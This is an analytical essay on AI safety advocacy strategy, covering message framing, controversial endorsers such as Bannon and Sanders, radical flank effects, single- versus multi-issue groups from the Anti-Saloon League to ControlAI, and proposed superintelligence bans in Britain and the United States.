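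The campaign against nuclear testing illustrates how a partial success can weaken support for a wider goal. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, American campaigners drew attention to radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which dealt with most of the fallout. The nuclear powers moved their tests underground and went on building weapons. The treaty was worth having, but parents who had joined out of fear for their children's health had much less reason to keep protesting against the arms race.

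Direct explanation can work, at least with a willing audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

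The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI development went largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%, but the average rose by only six points, and 61% did not change their answer. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved the most, with nine raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

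The survey had no control group, and people who thought the chance was 50% before the talk are very different from the general public. It also measured how worried they were, not what they had understood. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that newcomers instinctively avoid the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest they might do so because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond more to things they can relate to themselves. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

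### Arriving through harms people already feel

John Sherman would answer that almost nobody goes to a Harvard book talk. He told Transformer that the aim is to persuade people "that they can make a difference", not that superintelligence is bad. In a family where the father dislikes his employer's new AI policy and a teenager spends hours with ChatGPT, each person already has a reason to listen. Sherman wants ordinary people to start conversations about AI in their own communities, where listeners would trust them more than an outside expert.

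Sherman took a different route. He worked in television and video and knew nothing about AI until he came across a 2023 TIME article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone on Earth. Trippenbach and colleagues think that people who respond to such warnings are unusual, and that the safety community consists largely of them. If so, Sherman is right not to generalise from his own experience, and campaigners who want to explain superintelligence to everybody may be wrongly assuming that others will respond as they did.

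Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Sherman about where to start. Like Max Tegmark, they think testing rules won in a campaign about children could later cover catastrophic risk, but they think this depends on whether campaigners keep presenting each harm as a sign that AI companies need general supervision.

Britain's Online Safety Act is some evidence that a law can reach beyond the case that prompted it. The 2026 post traces the act partly to Molly Russell, a girl whose death a coroner attributed in part to harmful online content. The act went well beyond harm to children, and the regulator can extend its rules. But the act's wider duties still concerned the same platforms and similar content, so adding them took less imagination than it would take to move from a chatbot that harms a child to a system that escapes human control.

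### An experiment that would help decide

A fairly ordinary survey experiment could test both views. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of four groups. The first group would read nothing about AI, the second would read about its effects on jobs or children, and the third would read about loss of control. The fourth would read about jobs or children and then about how the same lack of supervision could lead to loss of control. The texts for the last three groups would be equally long.

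A few weeks later, everyone would say whether they supported a specific law requiring outside audits of frontier models, even if it delayed new products. They would also explain in their own words what the audits were for, and choose between that law and an age limit for chatbots, assuming Congress could pass only one. If the fourth group supported audits more than the third, Sherman's route would look better. If the second group supported them less than the people who read nothing, the worry about distraction would be justified.

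The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups. Hoes and Gilardi recruited considerably more. The researchers should also ask participants whether they support a pause, because a message that wins support for audits might not win support for a policy that requires more sacrifice.

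Survey respondents have to read the text, but outside a survey most people would ignore a message about loss of control and some would click on one about their children. A message that persuades half as large a share of its readers still persuades more people if three times as many read it. Campaigners could test this by sending different first emails to randomly chosen supporters and counting how many in each group later contact a legislator about frontier models.

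## What controversial partners cost

People judge a proposal partly by who supports it, so even a well-worded campaign can lose support because of one of its supporters. A reputational spillover is a change in how people judge one group because of what its partners say or do. Some partners, such as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, are controversial for their general politics, and others for particular things they have said or done.

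### Disliked endorsers

Few voters will read an AI bill. Scholars cited by Boudreau (2016) argue that people who know little about policy can still make reasonable decisions by using shortcuts, such as the position of a party they know. Sanders's support for a bill may therefore win over voters who trust him and lead voters who dislike him to oppose it.

Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, compared these two effects in survey experiments during the 2008 presidential campaign. Participants gave their opinions on immigration and home foreclosure policies that both Barack Obama and John McCain supported. Some read only a description of the policy, while others also learned that one of the candidates supported it. Neither candidate's support made his own party's supporters any keener on the policy, but it made the other party's supporters more likely to oppose it. In another experiment, President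 Bush's endorsement put off Democrats without persuading Republicans. Party labels did not seem to have this polarising effect.

A famous supporter could therefore make a campaign lose votes on one side without gaining any on the other. But Nicholson studied presidents and presidential candidates during an election, when party feeling is strong. Bannon has never run for office, and many people may not care what he thinks about AI.

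### Whether opposed names cancel out

The Future of Life Institute deliberately recruits public figures with opposing politics. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Sanders, Ralph Nader and Glenn Beck were "fighting for the same thing". The theory is that a Republican who sees Sanders's name will also see Bannon's and conclude that the proposal is not left-wing, but each reader may notice only the name they dislike.

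The table shows how much this could matter in a hypothetical electorate of 40% Democrats, 40% Republicans and 20% independents. With no names attached, 60% of each group support a proposal. A disliked name lowers support by ten points in the opposite party, and a liked name has no effect.

| Names on the proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
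| Sanders only | 60% | 50% | 60% | 56% |
| Bannon only | 50% | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| Both, if they cancel out | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Both, if people notice only the name they dislike | 50% | 50% | 60% | 52% |

If the names don't cancel out, the pair does more damage than either man alone. Nicholson's results fit the last row better, because endorsements from people's own side had no positive effect to offset the negative one. However, none of the reported experiments showed people two opposed names together.

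Support from political opponents could also help without persuading anyone directly. *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) reports two survey experiments, on oil drilling and immigration. When participants learned that the parties were far apart on an issue, they relied more on party endorsements and less on the quality of the arguments. Seeing Bannon and Sanders together might convince people that AI is not a party issue, so that they pay more attention to the proposal itself. This would work only while the parties had not taken opposite sides.

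A campaign could also present different endorsers to different audiences. In divided societies, candidates often need votes from outside their own ethnic group. *Endorsements and Voting in Divided Societies*, by Arriola, Choi and Gichohi, describes how these candidates seek endorsements from leaders those voters follow. AI campaigners could similarly send conservatives a letter from Bannon's circle and progressives one from Sanders's. Journalists would soon find both letters, but each audience would see the friendlier name first.

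### Headlines about the Superintelligence Statement

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a conditional ban, was a large trial of this approach. According to the Future of Life Institute, which organised it, almost 65,000 people signed. They included eight Nobel laureates, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, seven former members of Congress, and Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser.

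The institute's own newsletter listed the scientists first and put Bannon in its fifth group of names, but journalists chose differently. O'Brien's (2025) headline, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, named no scientist. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Hinton, but put Bannon before him in the first sentence. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) ran pictures of Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon. These are only a few articles, but they show that organisers can't control which signatories the public hears about.

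The unusual mix of names probably helped the statement get into the news. But the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause also got wide coverage, without Bannon.

Polls do not show whether the controversial signatories helped or hurt. Futurism's *Steves Unite* cites a survey in which about 64% of respondents said nobody should build superintelligence until it is proven safe or controllable. Five months later, the Pro-Human AI Declaration's poll found slightly higher support for a prohibition. The questions and samples differed, so the results can't establish a trend, but there is no sign that support collapsed after Bannon signed. Both polls measured support for the demand, not reactions to its supporters, and most respondents had probably never heard who signed.

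### The Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, 2026, the same institute put Bannon and Sanders on one programme in Washington. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, listed other speakers, including Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic over safety fears; Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers; Archbishop Salvatore Cordileone of San Francisco; Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals; and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. Several hundred people attended, according to Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*.

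Sanders and Bannon both wanted tougher rules and attacked the industry's power, but they disagreed about the remedy. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology. He also said Congress was too slow, so any slowdown would need executive action.

Journalists mostly treated the event as a sign that concern about AI crosses party lines, as the organisers wanted. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) described the poles of American politics "coming together", and CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026) mentioned "bipartisan momentum". But the two men also drew attention away from the other participants. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quoted only Sanders, Bannon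 and Representative Greg Casar, and did not mention the union leaders or the clergy, who included an archbishop.

Favourable coverage does not show how voters reacted, and no published poll seems to have varied the names. A survey experiment could test their effect by randomly assigning people to see the same proposal with Sanders's name, Bannon's, both or neither.

The Assembly's effect on politicians is no clearer. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day, but leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown the weekend before, so she had other reasons to speak up. Trump had already dismissed the companies' warnings as exaggerated. Two weeks later, the Senate's talks on an AI safety bill stalled over its contents.

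Sharing a stage with Sanders can also make Republican support harder to win, whether or not voters like him. In his speech, he called Trump's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing". The campaigners need Republican votes and probably the president's signature, and a Republican who had appeared on the same programme could expect questions about the remark.

### When extreme groups help moderates

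Bannon and Sanders are controversial mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. A radical flank, by contrast, is a group within a movement whose aims or tactics are more extreme than the other groups'. It might make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look unreasonable.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments, one on animal rights (1,116 participants) and one on climate (1,656). Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, for example, the first group wanted either a 15-year phase-out of fossil fuels in cars and heating or an end to all fossil fuels within a year.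 It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

The table gives the average ratings of the moderate group. The animal-rights experiment used a 7-point scale and the climate experiment a 100-point scale.

| Rating of the moderate group | First group's tactics | Animal rights | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Peaceful | 5.01 | 69.3 |
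| Support | Extreme | 5.25 | 73.2 |
| Identification with the group | Peaceful | 4.09 | 53.8 |
| Identification with the group | Extreme | 4.44 | 59.0 |
| Willingness to act for the group | Peaceful | not measured | 48.9 |
| Willingness to act for the group | Extreme | not measured | 53.1 |

Extreme tactics by one group increased support for the other among both Republicans and Democrats. The gains were small, about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. The group that used the extreme tactics lost support, which fell from 3.94 to 2.99 in the animal-rights experiment.

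Extreme aims did not have the same effect. They slightly increased identification with the moderate group in the first experiment but did not increase support for it in either experiment. If PauseAI campaigns peacefully, its demand to halt AI development might therefore do little to make an audit law look moderate to the public.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues tested reactions to a British protest over university catering and an American one against fracking. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the first experiment, but in the second it only lowered support for the radicals. A summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments, on causes including animal rights and opposition to abortion, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause.

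Whether people see one group or two may explain much of the difference. Simpson and colleagues presented two separately named groups, one right after the other, which made the contrast easy to notice. The researchers suggest that moderates could strengthen the effect by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals, and warn that opponents could weaken or even reverse it by convincing the public that the groups are closely aligned.

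The radical flank effect is a poor argument for inviting an extreme group into a coalition, because moderates benefit from the contrast with it, and a formal alliance makes that contrast harder to see.

### A dismissal and an attack

An organisation is more exposed to statements by its own staff than to those by its allies. The Center for AI Safety's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* announced that Sherman, a journalist, would turn AI risk into "a kitchen-table conversation". The center parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced in which Sherman told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and "burn them down". The center said the connotations of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the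 public would reasonably want to shut the work down once it understood the danger.

A commenter on an effective altruism forum, dirk, thought the center's response gave in to a pressure campaign and made invalid complaints look valid. No one has measured how the clips or the departure affected the center's standing with legislators or the public.

In the second case, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, early on April 10, 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he was allegedly trying to enter. He had written online about extinction risk from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over about two years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

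Anyone can post in a public chat, and these messages are not evidence that PauseAI encouraged the attack or knew about it. It would be just as unfair to blame people who want audits of frontier models because they share some of the suspect's fears. (Police arrested two other people for shooting at the house within the next two days. They reportedly had no connection to him.)

The experiments on radical flanks are a poor guide to the political effects of such an attack, because they compared organised groups with declared tactics, while the suspect in this case was an individual. Transformer argues that the attack strengthens the case for a broad movement, because organising gives angry people something useful to do. It notes that the climate movement grew very large without a matching rise in the danger to oil executives. The analogy is reasonable, but the climate movement could have avoided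 such violence for many other reasons.

### Shared money and the cost of refusing partners

Leicht warned in 2025 that people would blame any popular movement's worst moments on everyone who works on AI safety. Most people know little about the field, so a badly judged protest could be the first thing they hear about it. He cites the damage Sam Bankman-Fried's downfall had already done to the field. Leicht accepts that radical activists can help moderates when the public sees the two groups as clearly distinct. But he thinks this is very unlikely if the same donors fund both, because an opponent can then trace the protesters' and policy experts' money to the same source.

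Research on political parties gives this some support. In three survey experiments reported in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison found that people were less inclined to follow their party's endorsement of a policy when they learned that lobbyists or campaign donors were behind it. If the same holds for advocacy groups, shared funding could weaken an endorsement even when nobody has behaved badly.

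Refusing every controversial partner would not give the AI safety field a clean reputation. Transformer quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil." A safety group that works alone is still open to such attacks and has fewer allies to defend it. It may also seem to look down on other groups. Partners' reputations can suffer too, since a union that joins a safety campaign takes on some of the suspicion directed at effective altruism.

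### How close the association is

Signing a statement, sharing a stage and sharing staff or money are quite different commitments.

| Form of association | What the groups share | What critics can most easily hold against a group | Ways to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing one statement | One text | The text, and its willingness to appear beside the other names | Withdraw the signature |
| Sharing a stage | A programme, photographs and headlines | What others said at the event | Decline the next invitation, though the photographs remain |
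| Sharing staff or money | People, budgets and perhaps decisions | Much of what the shared staff or funded group says and does | Dismiss someone or end a grant, which may itself become news |

Almost 65,000 people have signed the Superintelligence Statement. Some of them have surely done something terrible, but it would be unreasonable to blame the other signatories for that. Organisers are more exposed to blame than signatories, because they choose whom to invite and which names to promote.

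Partners also speak to their own audiences. Six days before the Assembly, Joe Allen, Bannon's associate and an early figure in Humans First, addressed a hard-right crowd in Dallas. Smith (2026) reports in *AI loses a Dallas debate* that Allen called a data center an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" and said, "These immigrants are out of control." The comparison may have appealed to that crowd, but many progressives would find it offensive. A group that had only signed a letter with Allen could say that it disagreed, while one that employed him would have to defend or dismiss him.

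The accounting rule for comparing coalitions treats reputational damage as a reduction in a bill's chance of passing. Suppose a broad alliance has 20 partners, and each has a 2% chance per year of causing a serious scandal, independently of the others. The chance of at least one scandal in a year is about 33%. In the earlier example, the broad strategy was worth 0.15 and the narrow one 0.10. If a scandal halved the broad bill's chance of passing, the broad strategy's value would fall by 0.075, so the expected loss would be about 0.025, or half of its lead. This assumes people always blame the whole alliance. If the partners had only signed a statement together, and people blamed the alliance for one scandal in ten, the expected loss would be about 0.0025.

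## Single-issue and multi-issue organisations

Campaigners who avoid controversial partners still have to decide how many causes their own organisation will take up. ControlAI works only on the danger from superintelligence, while the Future of Life Institute unites unions, churches and conservatives behind 33 principles. An organisation's agenda and its membership are separate choices, because a group with a single demand can recruit almost anyone who supports it.

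### What each form can do

A single-issue group can judge every politician by how they vote on one bill. Suppose an incumbent would normally win a district by 51,000 votes to 49,000, and a safety group has 3,000 members there who usually split evenly between the parties. If the incumbent opposes an audit bill and all 3,000 vote for the challenger, 1,500 votes change sides and the incumbent loses by 50,500 to 49,500.

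A multi-issue group may have less influence on that bill even with twice as many members. Suppose 6,000 of its members normally support the incumbent because of his positions on wages, schools and health care. If one in ten would switch their vote over AI, the incumbent loses only 600 votes and still wins.

A single-issue group's electoral threat depends on close elections and on members who really would abandon their usual party. Such a group also has little to trade. If a senator wants help with a housing bill, a group that works only on frontier AI can't offer any, so it can only compromise by weakening its own demand.

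A multi-issue group can concede on one issue to gain on another, recruit people with different concerns, and keep working when one issue fades. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, turned to birth defects after vaccines had nearly eliminated polio in the United States. But newer causes can displace a multi-issue group's original aim unless the group protects it, for example with a separate budget.

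### Why lobbyists specialise

In 1990 the political scientist William Browne published a study of the many organisations that lobbied on American farm policy. Each concentrated on a few narrow issues and built a reputation for knowing about them. Browne called these areas issue niches. Most of the organisations neither fought each other nor formed alliances.

AI groups can often avoid each other in the same way. A parents' group working on chatbots and a safety group working on frontier audits may have no reason to meet until a preemption clause affects both. By then, they may have little experience of bargaining with each other.

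Virginia Gray and David Lowery developed the idea in 1996 by borrowing from ecology, where a niche is the set of conditions and resources a species needs to survive. They surveyed organisations that lobbied in six American states and concluded that groups specialised mainly because they competed with similar groups for members and money, and less because they competed for access to officials. If AI politics works like this, two safety nonprofits that make the same demand and rely on the same grantmaker are closer rivals than a safety nonprofit and a union. The two nonprofits each have a reason to look different to donors, whether or not the difference helps to pass a law.

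### How specialised groups worked together in Chicago

In *Niche Activism*, Levitsky (2007) found more cooperation among gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender organisations in Chicago than a theory based on competition would predict. In 2000 Levitsky interviewed 31 founders and leaders of 15 such organisations. Some of the organisations specialised in lobbying and lawsuits, and others in protest, services or cultural work. Levitsky also used newsletters, websites and press reports to map which organisations had worked together in the previous year.

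Organisations cooperated most closely with others of the same type. Three legal groups arguably competed for the same money and supporters, but their lawyers consulted each other on cases and met colleagues from other organisations twice a year to plan national strategy. Groups of different types also helped each other. Lambda Legal, which brought lawsuits, advised an education group on school policies, and the education group told school officials what one of Lambda's victories meant for them.

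Separate organisations could also use tactics that would have been awkward for a single one. The lobbyist Rick Garcia discovered that county officials were promising gay groups an antidiscrimination law while telling conservatives something else. He told the protest group Queer Nation, whose members disrupted a board meeting by throwing waffles. Garcia sat there in a suit and said he couldn't control them, and the board's president later asked him how they could move forward. This would not have worked if the protesters had been on Garcia's staff.

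Leaders of groups for people of colour said the large advocacy organisations neglected racial discrimination and other concerns of these groups' members. They still valued the large organisations' lawyers and lobbyists, and thought they did a necessary part of the movement's work.

Levitsky's interviews show how leaders of well-known groups understood their movement, but not whether dividing the work got more laws passed. These groups also served the same constituency, so one group's court victory could directly help another's members. AI groups have less in common. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says the climate movement's many groups fit together because they all want to slow and reverse warming. She wonders whether people worried about AI could ever agree on one goal.

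### The Anti-Saloon League

The Anti-Saloon League, an American single-issue group, combined a narrow demand with a broad membership. It began in Ohio in 1893 and became a national organisation two years later. It wanted to close saloons and eventually to ban the alcohol trade. The Prohibition Party had been running its own presidential candidates since 1872, on platforms that also included women's suffrage, and had never won much more than 2% of the vote. The League ran no candidates and instead supported Republicans or Democrats according to how they would vote on alcohol, even if they drank. Warren Harding, for example, drank whiskey but voted for Prohibition as an Ohio senator, before he became president.

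Most of the League's supporters came from Protestant churches. Methodists, Baptists, Presbyterians and Congregationalists disagreed about baptism and how to run a church, but tens of thousands of their congregations cooperated with the League. On a Sunday, a League speaker would give the sermon and then ask people to pledge a small monthly sum. Supporters of Prohibition needed to agree only on the measure itself, and they also included employers who wanted sober workers, reformers who blamed saloons for poverty and corrupt politics, and white Southerners who wanted to keep alcohol from Black people.

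The League showed its power in Ohio's 1905 election for governor. Myron Herrick, the Republican incumbent, had forced changes to a bill that would let residential districts ban saloons, so the League backed his Democratic opponent, John Pattison. Herrick had won by more than 100,000 votes two years earlier. He now lost by about 40,000, while the other Republicans running statewide won. Most of the AI super PACs' results in 2026 lack a comparison like the one these Republicans provide. Herrick had made other enemies too, but politicians in both parties took his defeat as a warning.

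The League started with local bans and moved on to state bans. In 1913 Congress overrode President Taft's veto to restrict shipments of alcohol into dry states. A constitutional amendment won a House majority of 197 to 190 in December 1914, but fell 61 votes short of the required two thirds. Three years later it passed the House by 282 to 128, with eight votes to spare, and enough states had ratified it by January 1919. The League also benefited from a federal income tax, which had made the government less dependent on alcohol taxes, and from the First World War, which had turned many people against German-American brewers.

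### After the League won

The League's method was better at getting legislators' votes than at persuading them to support Prohibition. Legislators who had voted for it to keep their seats had little reason to fund its enforcement. The League itself expected enforcement to be cheap, and Congress paid for far too few agents. The law also covered any drink with more than 0.5% alcohol, which disappointed people who had expected to keep beer and light wine.

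The leaders of the Anti-Saloon League were already arguing over whether to concentrate on enforcement or education when Wayne Wheeler, its chief lobbyist, died in 1927. Donations fell. The Depression then made the jobs and taxes from legal alcohol more attractive, and in June 1932 John D. Rockefeller Jr., whose family had been among the League's largest donors, publicly supported the repeal of Prohibition.

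The groups that campaigned for repeal also had one demand and members from both parties. The Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform, founded in 1929, showed that the League could no longer claim to speak for women. The states ratified repeal in December 1933, less than 14 years after the ban took effect.

A safety campaign could repeat the Anti-Saloon League's mistake by frightening 60 senators into voting for audits they don't believe in. Those senators could later refuse to fund the auditors. An audit law would at least need fewer people to cooperate than Prohibition did, because it would apply to a handful of companies instead of everyone who wanted to drink alcohol.

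The Woman's Christian Temperance Union had tried a much wider agenda. Frances Willard, its president from 1879 to 1898, adopted the motto "Do Everything" and campaigned for suffrage, kindergartens, prison reform and better working conditions as well as against alcohol. Membership grew from about 23,000 in 1881 to 138,000 in 1891. The extra causes probably attracted women who would not have joined for temperance alone, though a young organisation might have grown quickly anyway.

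Willard also allied the Union with the Prohibition Party, and in 1889 a group of members led by the Republican Judith Ellen Foster left in protest. Growth slowed in the 1890s. After Willard's death the Union concentrated more on alcohol, and membership rose from about 158,000 in 1901 to 245,000 in 1911. The broad agenda did not stop the Union from recruiting, and it gave many women political experience that they later used to win the vote. The Union's clearest loss came from siding with a political party, which the League avoided doing.

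### Four AI organisations

None of the main AI groups has the League's combination of a single demand, a large membership and money from that membership.

| Organisation | Main demand | Partners | Money | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Prohibit superintelligence | Individual politicians from many parties | No major funders disclosed | 125 British signatories by May 2026; a bill in Parliament |
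| PauseAI | Pause frontier development | Anyone who accepts the demand | Donations | Protests, mostly small |
| Encode | Several AI laws, on frontier models and on harm to young people | Young people, and co-sponsors of particular bills | Grants and donations | Co-sponsored California's SB 53 |
| Future of Life Institute | Ban on superintelligence, alongside 32 other principles | Unions, churches, conservatives and progressives | Mainly a huge gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 | Large public statements; lobbying on the EU's AI Act |

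PauseAI's design is the closest to the League's. Felix de Simone, an organiser at its American branch, told Transformer that it welcomes people with any worry about AI if they accept its proposed solutions. A pause seems well suited to this approach, since almost every opponent of AI would like it to slow down. But a pause in training the largest models would not help an illustrator whose work an existing image generator already copies. PauseAI also has no equivalent of the League's churches. Its American director, Holly Elmore, has said that protests stay small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

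Encode is a multi-issue group with a defined constituency, young people. Sneha Revanur founded it as a teenager in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, and it later took up catastrophic risk. Of the four groups, only Encode officially sponsored one of the American frontier AI laws now in force, California's SB 53. Its youth probably helped it get attention, but the bill also had a determined author, Scott Wiener, imposed only modest duties and went through a Democratic legislature.

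The Future of Life Institute has assembled the widest alliances, but its most concrete influence on a law came from specialist lobbying. It and other groups urged the European Union to cover general-purpose models in the AI Act, though ChatGPT's release probably did more to persuade legislators. A tax filing valued the institute's largest gift, from Vitalik Buterin, at about $665 million. The institute can therefore pay its staff for years without asking members for money, which makes it independent but does not give it a base of voters.

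### ControlAI and British politicians

ControlAI is the best test of how far a small group can get with a narrow message. According to Longterm Wiki, it grew out of the AI company Conjecture in 2023 and has no disclosed major funders. In December 2024 it began writing to British politicians it had never met. Its staff told them that superintelligence could cause human extinction and asked them to sign a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

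Andrea (2026) argues in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that governments will accept the burdens of preventing superintelligence only if they understand the danger. ControlAI therefore talks openly about extinction instead of starting with AI's effects on jobs or children.

By May 2026, 125 politicians had signed on to ControlAI's campaign, 93 in Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. About three staff members did most of the recruiting, in more than 160 meetings. These figures come from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Among politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting, nearly half signed afterwards. Those who agree to a meeting are probably more receptive than their colleagues, but the result shows that mentioning extinction does not put off every practical politician.

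The same post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed. Its authors disclose a conflict of interest, as they belong to an organisation that ControlAI staff helped to found.

| Campaign | Request | Supporters | Time | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | 125 politicians | 16 months | about 3 |
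| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | about 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 MPs signed a motion | 3.5 years | 10–20 |

ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year and Zero Hour about 45. But per staff member working on Parliament, ControlAI gained about 31 a year and Zero Hour between 22 and 45, so ControlAI was not clearly more efficient. The People's Pledge gained MPs' support faster, with 87 in a year compared with roughly 46 for ControlAI in 16 months. It had a big advantage, though, because 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, while ControlAI's subject was new to most of the people it met.

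Friends of the Earth works on many environmental issues, but its Big Ask campaign made a single demand, for a climate law, and obtained it in the Climate Change Act of 2008. More than 100 organisations joined the campaign, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, an average of about 300 per constituency. ControlAI has more than 200,000 people on its mailing list, but only a quarter are in Britain, or roughly 77 per constituency. According to lgonza, more than 10,000 emails from these subscribers directly won over only five to ten politicians. ControlAI can persuade some MPs, but it doesn't yet have enough subscribers in each constituency to credibly threaten them with defeat.

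### The British bill and the government's refusal

The signatures led to action in Parliament. ControlAI's supporters helped bring about two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

On September 8, Sobel then introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted it. The bill would outlaw AI systems capable of seriously damaging national security by overpowering or evading the human authorities responsible for them. It would also restrict the steps that lead to such systems, create criminal offences and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

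Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue a treaty. They came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, though BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI* reports that it was exploring other interventions. In February, under the previous prime minister, a minister had similarly told the Lords that the government would "legislate where necessary" (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Tuesday 3rd February 2026*).

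The letter had fewer signatories than ControlAI's statement, which 93 Westminster politicians had signed by May. The statement asked for binding rules but did not mention a ban, so some of its supporters may have disagreed with the letter's more specific demand. Others may not have seen the letter in time.

Focusing on a single issue could not overcome the government's control of parliamentary time. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, and ControlAI had mostly met politicians outside the government. By lgonza's count, ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Persuading one cabinet minister might therefore help more than gaining another 50 backbench signatures.

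The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on November 13. Six days later, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) called it the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. If so, the ban had still not had a full debate of its own. On November 30, Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This is close to the letter's request for international action, but it sets out a principle rather than a ban. ControlAI may have influenced the call, but so may the summer's AI break-ins and the AI companies' own warnings.

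A broader request did not get a quick result either. The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) reported on September 14 that Parliament's human rights committee wanted a comprehensive AI bill and a new system of oversight. The government had not introduced such a bill by the end of November.

### The American bill

On September 23, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar ban in Congress. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and companies would then need the department's approval before releasing advanced systems. Violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

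Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But its two initial sponsors were both progressives, whereas the British letter had signatories from rival parties. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". His group works on the same danger, so focusing on a single issue did not secure even the bill's most likely allies.

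ControlAI describes its American work as strictly non-partisan. By May 2026, with little more than one full-time employee, it had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices. A House member it persuades still has to consider party leaders, donors and voters who care more about other things. Unlike the Anti-Saloon League, which could offer such a member votes at the next election, ControlAI can mostly offer information.

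### Who coordinates the specialists

The separate constituency groups that Leicht recommends would avoid many arguments over a common platform, but someone would still have to decide how much money each cause gets.

Suppose one grantmaker gives $4 million to two groups working on frontier models and $6 million to three groups working on jobs, children and discrimination. Catastrophic risk then receives 40% of the field's money. A broad alliance might vote for a similar split, but here the grantmaker chose it without consulting the groups' members.

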